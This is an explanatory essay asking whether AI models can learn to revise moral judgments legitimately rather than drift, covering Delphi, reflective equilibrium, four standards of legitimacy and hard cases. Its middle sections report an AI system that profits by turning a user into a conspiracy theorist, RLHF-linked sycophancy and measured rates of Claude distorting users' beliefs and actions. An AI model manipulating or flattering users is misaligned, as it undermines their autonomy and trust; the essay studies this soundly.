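# Can AI models learn from examples how moral judgments ought to be revised?

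## What would a model have to learn in order to revise moral judgments?

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to give computer systems some grasp of right and wrong. Most of its work concerns moral judgments, which are views that some act, practice or person is right, wrong, good or bad. Researchers collect these judgments from people and train a model to reproduce them. But people also change their moral judgments, sometimes for good reasons. A change counts as a revision if it meets some standard of legitimacy, and as drift if it meets no such standard because pressure, repetition or clever wording produced it. Philosophers dispute which standard is right. Could a model learn from examples how to revise moral judgments, as well as which ones people currently hold?

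The models are mostly language models, neural networks trained to predict text. In the first and longest stage of training, a network's internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. In the process, the network learns much of what people write about right and wrong. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as moral questions paired with the answers the developers want. Preference training is fine-tuning on comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a separate model that scores answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons,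 without a scoring model.

### Verdict learning and revision learning

Training a model to reproduce moral judgments about cases is verdict learning. The model learns a function *f* from a case *c* to a verdict *v*:

*f*(*c*) = *v*

A model trained on pairs of cases and verdicts takes a case, such as "reading your daughter's diary", and returns a verdict, such as "wrong". Its answer counts as correct if it matches the verdict given by the people who supplied the data.

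Revision learning needs a different function. Let *V* be a set of moral views, containing both judgments and moral principles (general claims meant to cover many particular judgments). Let *n* be a new consideration: an argument, a fact, an awkward case. The model learns a function *g* that returns an improved set of views *V′*:

*g*(*V*, *n*) = *V′*

The output is a set of judgments because changing one can require changing others. It may be identical to the input, since many arguments are bad and don't justify any change. Most of the difficulty is in the word "improved". Without it, *g* would only predict how people's views will change, whether through revision or drift.

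### Delphi and what became of it

The best-known model trained to give moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter language model, which already had extra training in common-sense questions, on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from sources such as Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum and the Dear Abby advice column. On situations held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the human ones 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a leading general-purpose model of the time, matched them 60.2% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty.

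Delphi handled added detail well. It judged "killing a bear" as "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" as "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" as "it's wrong". These are verdicts on three different cases, so none of them revises another, and the verdict on "killing a bear" stays the same throughout.

We learn more from Delphi's failures. It judged practising drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and performing genocide "wrong" but "okay" if it created jobs. A person who noticed that they held two conflicting views like these would feel obliged to give one up. Delphi had no mechanism for comparing its verdicts, so a conflict between them did not lead it to revise either one.

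Critics objected that Delphi, a model trained on conflicting opinions, could not even serve as a starting point for ethical theory. Jiang and colleagues replied that starting judgments need not agree, because reflective equilibrium, the most common method in moral philosophy, "explicitly aims at reconciling inconsistencies among moral judgments". But they conceded that Delphi does not reconcile these inconsistencies in the way the method requires. They list as open problems how to get a model to reflective equilibrium and how a moral model could change as societies do.

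Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts how visitors coaxed racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of Delphi's public demonstration, and how the site added a disclaimer within days and, soon afterwards, three boxes to tick before anyone could ask a question. The research continued, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to repair the model.

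To make Delphi+, researchers had annotators review Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the demonstration and correct those they judged wrong, then trained the model again with the results. When tested on statements that a given group of people has a given human right, Delphi had failed to affirm 1.3% of them, and Delphi+ failed to affirm 0.7%. The verdicts improved, but the model was copying revisions that the annotators had made.

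DelphiHYBRID comes closer because it weighs judgments against principles. It breaks a query into parts and paraphrases, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts derived from ten moral rules such as "do not kill". It then marks which verdicts conflict, and a solver looks for the answer that leaves the least conflict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. However, the system settles one query at a time and does not change the rules or the underlying model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium".

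In the 2025 Delphi paper, GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the crowdworkers' verdicts with no examples and none of Delphi's special training, up from GPT-3's 60.2%. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Models seem increasingly to learn verdicts from general training, which makes verdicts less interesting to teach.

Research has nonetheless focused mostly on verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. In October 2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity* still described label prediction as the predominant approach. Other work changes a model's moral judgments one by one. *CounterMoral* (2026) is a benchmark for model editing, which overwrites a single association inside a trained model. One item replaces the judgment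 that confessing to a mistake demonstrates "accountability" with the judgment that it demonstrates "self-incrimination". The edit changes the judgment without supplying a reason, and an editor could just as easily make the opposite change.

### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method in which a person adjusts judgments and principles to each other until they fit. The term also refers to the state the method aims at. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave the method its standard form in 1971, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It usually starts from considered judgments, which a person makes while reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

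Someone might believe that lying is wrong, that a mechanic may not lie about bad brakes to spare a customer worry, and that a doctor may lie about a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress. The judgment about the doctor conflicts with the principle. In narrow reflective equilibrium, this person largely keeps the judgments and narrows the principle to say that lying is wrong except to spare people distress over something they can do nothing about. The person's beliefs are now consistent, but the person has learned little.

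In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories, both moral and non-moral. In the doctor's case, they might ask what dying patients say they want to know, what those patients would do with their last months if they knew, and whether respect for a person includes letting them make that choice. The person may then give up the judgment about the doctor. Every starting judgment is open to change, including the ones the person is surest of, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points".

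Philosophers disagree about how much the starting judgments should count. Some give them a weak presumption, so that a person needs a reason to drop one. Others allow for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and adopts an entirely new outlook. The disagreement matters for *g* because it concerns how far *V′* may lie from *V*. The method also doesn't work like a calculation, because a principle or theory moves the equilibrium only if the person is won over to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Two careful people can start from the same views, meet the same argument and reach different conclusions, so there may be several acceptable values of *V′* for a given input.

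### One complete revision record

To learn *g* from examples, a model needs revision records, each describing a single change of view. A full record has five fields: the person's views before the change, what prompted it, the reasons given, the views afterward, and whether the person later endorsed the change.

One example is a well-known argument about meat from *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross, 2004). Fred has lost the ability to taste chocolate, and only a hormone that puppies' brains produce under prolonged suffering can restore it. So he keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic, and slaughters them at twenty-six weeks. He takes no pleasure in their pain and would gladly get the hormone some other way. Almost everyone condemns him. Yet Norcross argues that most meat in the United States comes from animals that live in comparable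 misery, and that most people who eat it would lose a taste they enjoy but be no less healthy without it. If no morally relevant difference separates Fred from a customer who knows how the animals live, then anyone who condemns Fred must also condemn the customer.

Ana, an invented reader, eats factory-farmed meat and comes across this argument.

| Field | Ana's record |
|---|---|
| Views before | Hurting dogs for pleasure is wrong. Buying factory-farmed meat is acceptable. Principle: it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly for nothing more than someone's pleasure. |
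| What prompted the change | Norcross's argument that no relevant difference separates the two cases. |
| Reasons given | "I don't need the meat, I just like it. Every excuse I came up with would have excused Fred as well." |
| Views after | Hurting dogs for pleasure is wrong. Buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. The principle stands. |
| Later endorsed? | Yes. A year on, having read several replies to Norcross, Ana still holds the new view. |

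Ana changed her judgment about meat, but logic alone did not determine which judgment she should change. Giving up her judgment about dogs would have made the two agree just as well, although she would then have had to give up the principle too.

Ana could instead have started by revising the principle and decided that human pleasure does sometimes justify severe animal suffering. But as long as she accepts that the two cases are alike, any principle that excuses the meat-eater also excuses Fred, so she would have to give up her judgment about dogs.

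Or she could have looked for a relevant difference, which would let her keep all her initial views. Most replies to the argument do this, and Norcross considers several. One is that consumers don't hurt the animals themselves, but we would think no better of Fred if he had hired someone to do it. Another is that farm animals are less rational than puppies, but this is doubtful for pigs, and Fred would not be excused if he had chosen especially stupid puppies. A third is that we care more about dogs, but this describes our feelings without showing whether they reflect a morally relevant difference.

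Norcross spends the longest on the reply that one customer makes no difference to so large an industry. He supposes that producers cut back only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and that they then raise 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cutback, so on average each spares 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds a year, which is the number he supposes one person eats. He admits that the threshold is a guess, but the reasoning holds for other thresholds as long as the cutback grows in proportion to the threshold.

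Differences between cases can bear on different questions. Abbate argues in *Meat Eating and Responsibility* that social pressure and ingrained habit give meat-eaters a partial excuse that a puppy torturer lacks. On this view, meat-eaters deserve less blame than the torturer, but buying the meat is still wrong. Ana could accept all of this and hardly change her record. A model that treated Abbate's argument as a successful defence of eating meat would have misread it, and learning *g* would partly involve catching such mistakes.

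### Why want a model that revises?

One reason is that today's judgments probably contain mistakes. People in the past confidently held moral views that now look appalling, and it would be odd if ours were the first period to get everything right. A verdict learner copies these mistakes. If it is trained on Ana's neighbours, it will call factory farming acceptable for as long as they do, however good the argument against it. If a great many people came to rely on such a model, its mistakes might become hard to correct, a danger called value lock-in.

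The other reason is that new situations keep arising that nobody's existing judgments cover. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares this to the machine learning problem of training a model on one range of inputs and then needing it to handle inputs outside that range. We learn to apply our moral concepts to familiar cases, and philosophy partly consists of extending them to unfamiliar ones, which sometimes means revising the old practice too. His example is also someone who decides that eating meat is wrong after all. He worries particularly about manipulation. A system far better than any human at predicting how people respond to what it tells them would constantly have to decide what counts as manipulating them. It often couldn't just ask, because the way it phrased the question might determine the answer.

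Carlsmith doesn't conclude that AI systems must get all of philosophy right, since many errors are survivable and a system that is unsure can often consult people. He also doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a moral concept. We may care that it is extended our way without being able to spell out what our way is. If he is right about that, examples become a more attractive way to teach, since nobody could write the rules down, but they also become harder to grade.

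### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Psychologists study how people in fact revise their moral judgments, and the findings are not especially flattering. *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* reviews evidence that many consumers are not fully convinced they ought to eat less meat, and attributes their resistance to motivated reasoning (finding fault with conclusions they would rather not reach) and social proof (taking their cue from what others do). Many real people in Ana's position would feel uncomfortable for a short time after reading Norcross, then carry on as before.

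How people ought to revise their moral judgments is a question for moral philosophy, and we can't answer it by counting how many readers carried on. Reflective equilibrium is one proposed answer. Jiang and colleagues drew the same distinction for verdicts when they insisted that Delphi describes what people think is wrong and does not establish what is wrong. The distinction also applies to revision, since a model could predict perfectly how each of Norcross's readers will react without identifying which of them reacted well.

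Whether a model can learn how people ought to revise their moral judgments from records of how they do revise them is a further question, partly about machine learning and partly about philosophy. Training makes a model more likely to reproduce patterns in its data, and these data describe what people did. Two of the five fields in a revision record, the person's reasons and whether they still endorse the change later, are included to counter this. Ana gave reasons for her change and stood by it a year later, which is evidence that the change was a good one. This evidence is imperfect, since people also give bad reasons and continue to endorse their mistakes.

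## What distinguishes a legitimate revision from drift?

Ana's reasons and her later endorsement count in favour of her new view of meat, but philosophers disagree about what makes such a change good and what is only a sign that it is. Four standards have serious support: how well the new views fit together, what caused the change, who endorses it, and whether the new views are closer to the truth. Ana's change does well on the first three, and nobody can check the fourth directly. For other changes, the standards lead to very different verdicts.

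### Fit

On this standard, a change from *V* to *V′* is a revision if *V′* is closer to wide reflective equilibrium than *V* was. Views get closer when conflicts among a person's judgments, principles and background theories disappear, or when the views survive comparison with more rivals. Coherence here means logical consistency plus mutual support that isn't circular. Suppose someone thinks that nobody should be very badly off and defends this with the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. If they accept the theory only because they already hold that judgment, the theory gives it no further support. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, therefore required background theories to draw on judgments other than the ones they are used to defend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

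The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium is that bad judgments can fit together as well as good ones. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had shown why a person's initial confidence in a moral belief should make the belief credible. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave the example of someone who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random. A person could hold this view while calm, well informed and disinterested, and it would then qualify as a considered judgment, because the usual conditions concern only the person's circumstances. Their worry suggests a stricter rule, admitting only judgments that the person is already justified in holding.

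Defenders answer that filtering the starting judgments in advance would require moral and epistemic criteria, which reflection itself is supposed to settle. They add that no method guarantees reasonable conclusions. A scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, for example, can follow every laboratory procedure and still reach unreasonable ones. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's main defenders, agrees that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still end up with principles they are not justified in accepting.

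This is a fair defence of a method for philosophers, but fit still seems a weak test of revision because it measures progress from wherever a person starts. If the believer in random killing drops his last humane scruple, his views fit together better than before.

Filtering judgments can also prevent good revisions. Rawls proposed discarding judgments in which a person has little confidence. But someone with far-right commitments might feel a faint, confused attraction to equality and liberty. Discarding his hesitant judgments would remove the only ones that might have led him to better views. A revision record that lists only a person's firm convictions under "views before" would have the same defect.

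People can also settle on mistakes in reasoning. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely on the next spin of a fair wheel. Many people reason this way, accept the general rule when someone states it, and see no conflict between the two. At least one nineteenth-century logic textbook taught it. One reply is to appeal to wide equilibrium, since a person who takes probability theory into account will find that the fallacy conflicts with it. Stich and Nisbett suggested relying on the equilibrium of experts instead. That works for roulette, but people who disagree about morality usually also disagree about who the moral experts are.

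Ana's case shows another weakness, since excusing Fred would have made her views just as consistent. The philosopher David Copp objected that if a standard of justification lets people move between equilibria while the facts stay the same, the standard itself drifts. For such cases, Scanlon advises retracing the two paths to the point where they separate and asking which decision there was better. This is sensible, but it requires judging more than how well the views fit together.

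Peter Singer objects that some of the starting judgments come from evolved emotional reactions, which moral theory should not rely on. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain imaging by Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered personal cases like the footbridge. Singer argues that humans evolved to recoil from killing at close quarters because that was the only way to kill for most of our history, and that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference.

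If Singer's evolutionary story is convincing, a defender of wide equilibrium can add it to the background theories and revise the footbridge judgment. Singer thinks this makes the method "close to vacuous", since it can absorb every criticism. Scanlon largely agrees with the description but denies that it is damaging, because the method still rules out privileging or excluding any class of judgments before reflection begins. Either way, Singer's argument evaluates a view by its origin, which a check for fit does not do.

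### Cause

One standard distinguishes revision from drift by what caused the change of view. A change is a revision if the person made it because of a consideration that bears on the question. It is drift if it was caused by something that does not bear on the question, such as repetition, fatigue, fear of exclusion, or the order in which two cases came up. In principle, we can test this by varying one thing at a time. The argument probably caused the change if the person would still have changed their mind with a different speaker, wording and order. It probably didn't if they would have changed their mind after hearing a bad argument from the same speaker in the same setting.

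Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of scenarios affected even professional philosophers' moral judgments, and that neither expertise nor being asked to reflect reduced the effect. The philosophers themselves would call these influences irrelevant, which makes this the easiest kind of drift to identify.

Other influences are harder to classify. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever it was arguing for. An orator who could convince you of anything gives you no reason to believe what he says. But many ordinary attachments would also have formed toward something else in other circumstances. People come to love the town they grew up in, and would have loved a different one had they grown up there.

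Some influences that seem suspect also pass the test. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists through its content, without falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it. Perhaps the novel is a kind of brainwashing, or perhaps it offers a more compelling picture of how to live. We might not be able to tell which, even if we knew exactly how the novel affects its readers.

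We need moral views to decide what "bears on the question", so a standard that was supposed to judge moral changes from outside contains moral assumptions. For example, whether slaughterhouse footage is evidence or an appeal to squeamishness depends on whether animals matter morally. The best response to this problem is to use the standard mainly to rule out irrelevant influences. People who disagree about animals can agree that the order of the questions is irrelevant, and that being too tired to keep arguing is not a reason to change one's view.

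Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to existing beliefs as well as to changes in belief. They have a causal premise, that some process explains why people hold a belief, and an epistemic premise, that the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was correct. If both premises are true, the fact that people find the belief compelling gives it little support. Singer's argument about the footbridge has this form, as does the observation that a slaveholder is confident in slavery largely because his income depends on it.

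Debunking can go too far. Evolution presumably also explains why we think agony is bad and why we care about our children, and Singer doesn't want to give up either. A debunker therefore needs to show that the process behind a particular belief was unreliable about that belief, which for moral beliefs again requires some moral premises. Whether a belief is debunked can also change over time, since someone may acquire it for a bad reason and later come to hold it for good ones.

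### Endorsement

Perhaps a change is a legitimate revision if the person whose views changed approves of it. Under this endorsement standard, the judge could be the person's earlier self, their later self, or an idealized self who knows more and reasons better.

The later self is the easiest to consult, which is why a revision record has a field for it. But a brainwashed person may also approve of the change. A cult that changes a recruit's values also changes the values by which the recruit will judge the cult, so more thorough brainwashing produces more sincere approval. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about making paperclips could probably also get you to regard the process as seeing the light. Waiting a year before asking helps, because regret often comes once the pressure has gone. It helps more if the person has learned by then how the change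 came about and heard the best case against it. But if the change has damaged the person's ability to weigh that case, more time and information may not restore it.

A person's earlier self has not yet undergone any brainwashing, but often can't judge the change well. People can't always foresee what an experience will teach them, and they may lack the concepts that the new view depends on. The earlier self also holds the judgment in dispute. If slaveholders could have vetoed any change in their views that they disapproved of beforehand, few would have become abolitionists.

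One repair is to ask the earlier self which methods of changing her mind she approves of, instead of which conclusions. Many people would say in advance that they are willing to change their minds after a fair discussion but not after a week without sleep. Carlsmith points out that this treats a person's views about methods as infallible, although people criticize their methods too, often because of where they lead. The altruist generally approves of letting novels influence her, but she may reasonably make an exception when she learns what this one would do. It also isn't obvious why views about methods, or desires about desires, should outrank the rest. Someone who wants a colleague to suffer, and also wishes to be rid of that desire, has two conflicting desires, and calling one of them "higher" doesn't show that it should take priority.

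The remaining option is to judge revisions by what an idealized self would think. Carlsmith examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would value it after some process of idealization. By this standard, a revision is legitimate if it brings someone's views closer to those their idealized self would hold. This handles many cases well. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject it if she knew that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. Her idealized self would know this, so adopting the cause counts as drift.

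But there are many ways to idealize someone. A common proposal is to give the person full information, but a being who could hold all of it would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines. The patterns of light compute something that galaxy Joe can't explain to the original Joe, who would prefer a field of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He may be seeing something precious, or he may have become an alien. Under idealizing subjectivism, no independent fact about value could settle which, because the idealized self's attitudes are supposed to make things valuable.

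Full information also doesn't determine how much weight an intuition should get against an elegant principle, and people who learn the same facts in different orders may end up with different values. Letting the actual person choose the process for revising their values doesn't settle the matter, because actual people are confused and divided about that too. If the idealized person chooses, we need to know which idealized person, and many processes would each produce someone who approves of that process.

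Carlsmith allows that different idealizations might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. Few, for example, would leave a person wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. But he doubts that any one of them has special authority, and concludes that people must partly create the selves they become instead of trying to discover them. Small idealizations are less troublesome, since most people would trust their own judgment more after sleeping, learning the missing facts and hearing the other side. Beyond those improvements, two reasonable ways of idealizing further may lead to different values of *V′*, and somebody has to choose between them.

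### Truth

If there are moral facts, we could say that a change is a revision when it brings a person's views closer to those facts, for instance by making more of their judgments true, with serious matters counting for more. By this standard, the consistent believer in random killing goes wrong because he is mistaken about the moral facts. The other standards struggle to explain what is wrong with him.

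But nobody can directly measure how far a moral view is from the truth. When we say that abolitionists moved towards the truth, we rely on our own judgment that slavery is wrong. This judgment is about as secure as any we have, but it is still a moral judgment. For disputed questions such as Ana's, appealing to truth only restates the dispute.

Judging a revision by whether the new view is true also gives odd results when people are lucky. Suppose a man in 1800 tosses a coin to decide what to think of slavery, and it comes up "wrong". His views have improved, but we wouldn't want anyone to learn from his example. This is a serious defect for a model that must handle new cases, because the model needs to learn how to reach better views and not merely which view one person reached.

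The usual reply is that truth is the aim of revision, and that fit, cause and endorsement are evidence of whether a change has moved toward it. Scientists don't compare their theories with reality directly either. But they can run experiments whose results contradict a theory its supporters like, and it is unclear what the equivalent is in ethics.

### Which standard comes first?

How someone ranks these standards depends largely on what they think morality is. Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, so they put truth first. Some, including David Brink, treat reflective equilibrium as a way of gathering evidence about those facts. The cause of a revision matters to realists because it bears on reliability, just as it matters whether a thermometer responds to heat. Endorsement matters least, since a whole society can sincerely endorse a falsehood.

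Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true because a suitable procedure of reasoning would lead to it. Rawls claimed only as much objectivity for his theory as political purposes require, and said that the search for equilibrium "does not presuppose the existence of objective moral truths", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A constructivist will care most about fit, or about what an idealized self would accept, and will exclude pressure and trickery because they corrupt the procedure.

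Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the outlook of a person or a society. They can still say that someone has revised well by the standards of a given outlook, so fit and endorsement still matter. They have more trouble judging a change from one outlook to another, which may look like progress from the new outlook and corruption from the old one. Scanlon argues that relativism doesn't follow from the fact that careful people reach different equilibria. One of them may have made a mistake, and if neither did, we can judge both views equally justified without making justification relative to the person who holds them.

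Even someone who denies objective moral facts may care about fit. Carlsmith considers two explanations. Some people simply like their values to be systematic, and others want to avoid being exploited. In the standard example of exploitation, the money pump, a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York will pay a little for each swap of tickets and end up with her original ticket and less money. Carlsmith thinks both explanations are partly right but miss much of what makes ethics feel alive to him. They also support only logical consistency, which would protect a fanatic from money pumps just as well as anyone else.

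### A formal model of influenced preferences

The dispute over which self should judge becomes practical when an AI system can alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally. Its starting point is the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. This process has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. A policy *π* determines the agent's action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

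Carroll and colleagues added a set Θ of the human's possible cognitive states, which include beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state *θ* has its own reward function, and the rule *T* now governs how both *θ* and the world change. The AI's actions can therefore change the standard by which the human scores those actions. If no policy is best according to every *θ* the human might reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

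In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob originally scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third onward. So over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although the original Bob would have objected.

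Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that such a system could pursue.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes it profitable to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Makes any influence acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the starting preferences |
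| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have emerged without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the future ignored | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, treated as correct | Somebody must choose the version |
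| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Initial, final and privileged reward correspond closely to endorsement by the earlier, later and idealized self, and they have the same problems. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, a system that maximizes initial reward has an incentive to keep him one. Maximizing initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximized reward based on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

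The usual form of RLHF resembles final reward because people compare a model's answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced them. Flattery, for example, can make a reader approve of an answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this timing helps explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, whatever the merits.

The last objective in the table comes closest to avoiding the choice between selves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every possible version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

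*EU*θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*θ(inaction), for every *θ* in Θ

The system then picks a policy from this set only if no other policy in the set would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. No version ends up worse off than if the system had done nothing. But the two Bobs disagree so completely that only inaction qualifies. The same is true whenever a moral change is deep enough for the old and new selves to condemn each other, and a rule this cautious would forbid most moral argument.

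The most important result for revision is that the model leaves out the content of an influence, which can determine whether we find it acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can reverse our intuitions. Suppose Bob is a slaveholder, and the system can show him the testimony of people who have escaped. He would hate to see it, but afterwards he would want to see more. The numbers are the same, but the influence now looks like moral education. Knowing what a person approved of before and after is therefore not enough to tell revision from drift. We also need to know what the person saw or heard, and whether it was a reason to change their view. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because the model already assumes complete knowledge of what Bob wants in each state and how he moves between them.

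### Coding rules for real conversations

Researchers who study actual conversations have to distinguish legitimate revision from drift before philosophers agree on how to do it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to measure how often an AI model distorts people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It examined about 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To classify the conversations, the researchers needed written rules that separate the distortion of someone's values from their legitimate development.

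They first rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort value judgments, on a scale from none to severe. A conversation is rated none if the assistant helps the user work out what they themselves think. It is rated severe if the user systematically hands moral judgment over to the assistant, for example by asking dozens of times whether they are a good person. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe.

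The rules count a distortion as actual rather than potential only if the user took on a value or moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. Without clear evidence, the classifier outputs "unknown". Signs of legitimate development include pushing back before agreeing, feeling clarity or relief, reaching a position that matches one's deeper commitments, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". Changing a moral view after the assistant corrects a factual error does not count as distortion.

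These rules combine three of the standards. The need for a causal link to the AI comes from the standard of cause, the match with deeper commitments resembles fit, and the regret condition is endorsement by the later self. The rules deliberately leave out truth, because Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves. As a result, if an assistant talks a user out of despising his neighbours, and he later resents it and goes back to despising them, the episode awkwardly counts as distortion. Some of the softer signs are doubtful too. "You convinced me" is what an honest person says after hearing a good argument, and relief is a poor guide when the new view is more comfortable.

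The classifiers found no actual value distortion, compared with actual distortion of beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. This doesn't show that values are safe. The user's regret has to appear in the same transcript as the influence, and people who come to regret a moral view may never go back to tell the assistant. More fundamentally, a change in values so thorough that the user feels no regret can't meet the definition. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that distortion may have gone undetected, and they could not find any positive examples on which to check the value distortion classifier.

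In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of values or of anything else, received a thumbs-up more often than average. So approval at the time of the conversation is a poor substitute for the later endorsement in a revision record.

### Five hard cases

The standards are easier to compare on particular people, all invented here.

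- A lonely man joins a pacifist church for the company, and within a year believes that all killing is wrong.
- A merchant who has always tolerated slavery hears a woman describe the sale of her children, and becomes an abolitionist.
- A juror thinks a woman who killed her violent husband did nothing wrong. After two days of argument with eleven others, exhausted, she comes to agree with them. A week later she can't understand why.
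- A soldier who used to think every civilian death a tragedy now thinks they hardly matter, and considers his younger self naive.
- A philosopher accepts, step by step, an argument that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. She can't fault the argument, and she finds the conclusion repugnant.

| Case | Fit | Cause | Endorsement | Truth |
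|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | Passes | Fails | Earlier self: unclear. Later self: yes. Idealized self: perhaps not. | Depends on whether pacifism is right |
| Abolitionist | Passes | Passes, if testimony is a reason | Earlier self: probably not. Later self: yes. Idealized self: yes, on most versions. | Passes |
| Juror | No clear gain | Mostly fails | Earlier self: no. Later self: no. Idealized self: probably not. | Depends on whether the others were right |
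| Soldier | May pass | Disputed | Earlier self: no. Later self: yes. Idealized self: depends on the idealization. | Fails, on most moral views |
| Philosopher | Disputed | Passes | Earlier self: approves the method, not the result. Later self: reluctantly. Idealized self: unclear. | Unknown |

The convert and the philosopher show that we can't judge what caused a change in someone's views by how well the new views fit together. The convert got from his church a set of views that support each other and that he can live by, but he would have adopted another church's views just as readily. His position may improve. If he later studies the arguments for pacifism, and they would keep him a pacifist even if he lost all his friends, then he holds the belief because of those arguments, though he first adopted it out of loneliness. A record of his first year as a convert should then get a different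 label from a record of his first ten.

The philosopher responded only to argument, yet her views are less coherent than when she started. David Lewis wrote that we have no real equilibrium while our theories disagree with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. On that view, she hasn't finished revising and may still decide that her repugnance is evidence against one of the premises. Someone who gives intuitions less weight would say that she has finished, and that the repugnance is a habit she should learn to ignore.

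Even the juror's change of mind, which looks like the plainest case of drift, was only partly drift. Eleven people who had heard the same evidence disagreed with her, which was some reason to think she had missed something, so she would have been right to become less sure on the first morning. Hearing the same eleven opinions again for two days gave her no further reason, so most of the change came from exhaustion.

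The abolitionist and the soldier are the hardest to tell apart from written records. Each had an overwhelming experience that changed what he felt as well as what he thought. Each man's earlier self would probably have objected to the change, and his later self approves of it. Both could also say that they now see something they used to miss. The difference seems to be that the abolitionist learned what slavery does to people, while the soldier lost the ability to respond to what he already knew. But we can make this causal claim so confidently only because we already think that the sale of children and the deaths of civilians matter. A person labelling the two records without relying on any such view would have to give them the same label.

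## What records exist of people changing their moral views, alone and in discussion?

Unlike the invented examples of the abolitionist and the soldier, most real data on changes of moral view don't include a story. They consist only of an answer someone gave on one day and a different answer they gave on another, and some studies didn't record the first answer. Psychologists collected nearly all of these data to find out how moral judgment works, so they had no need to fill in all five fields of a revision record, and none of the studies below does.

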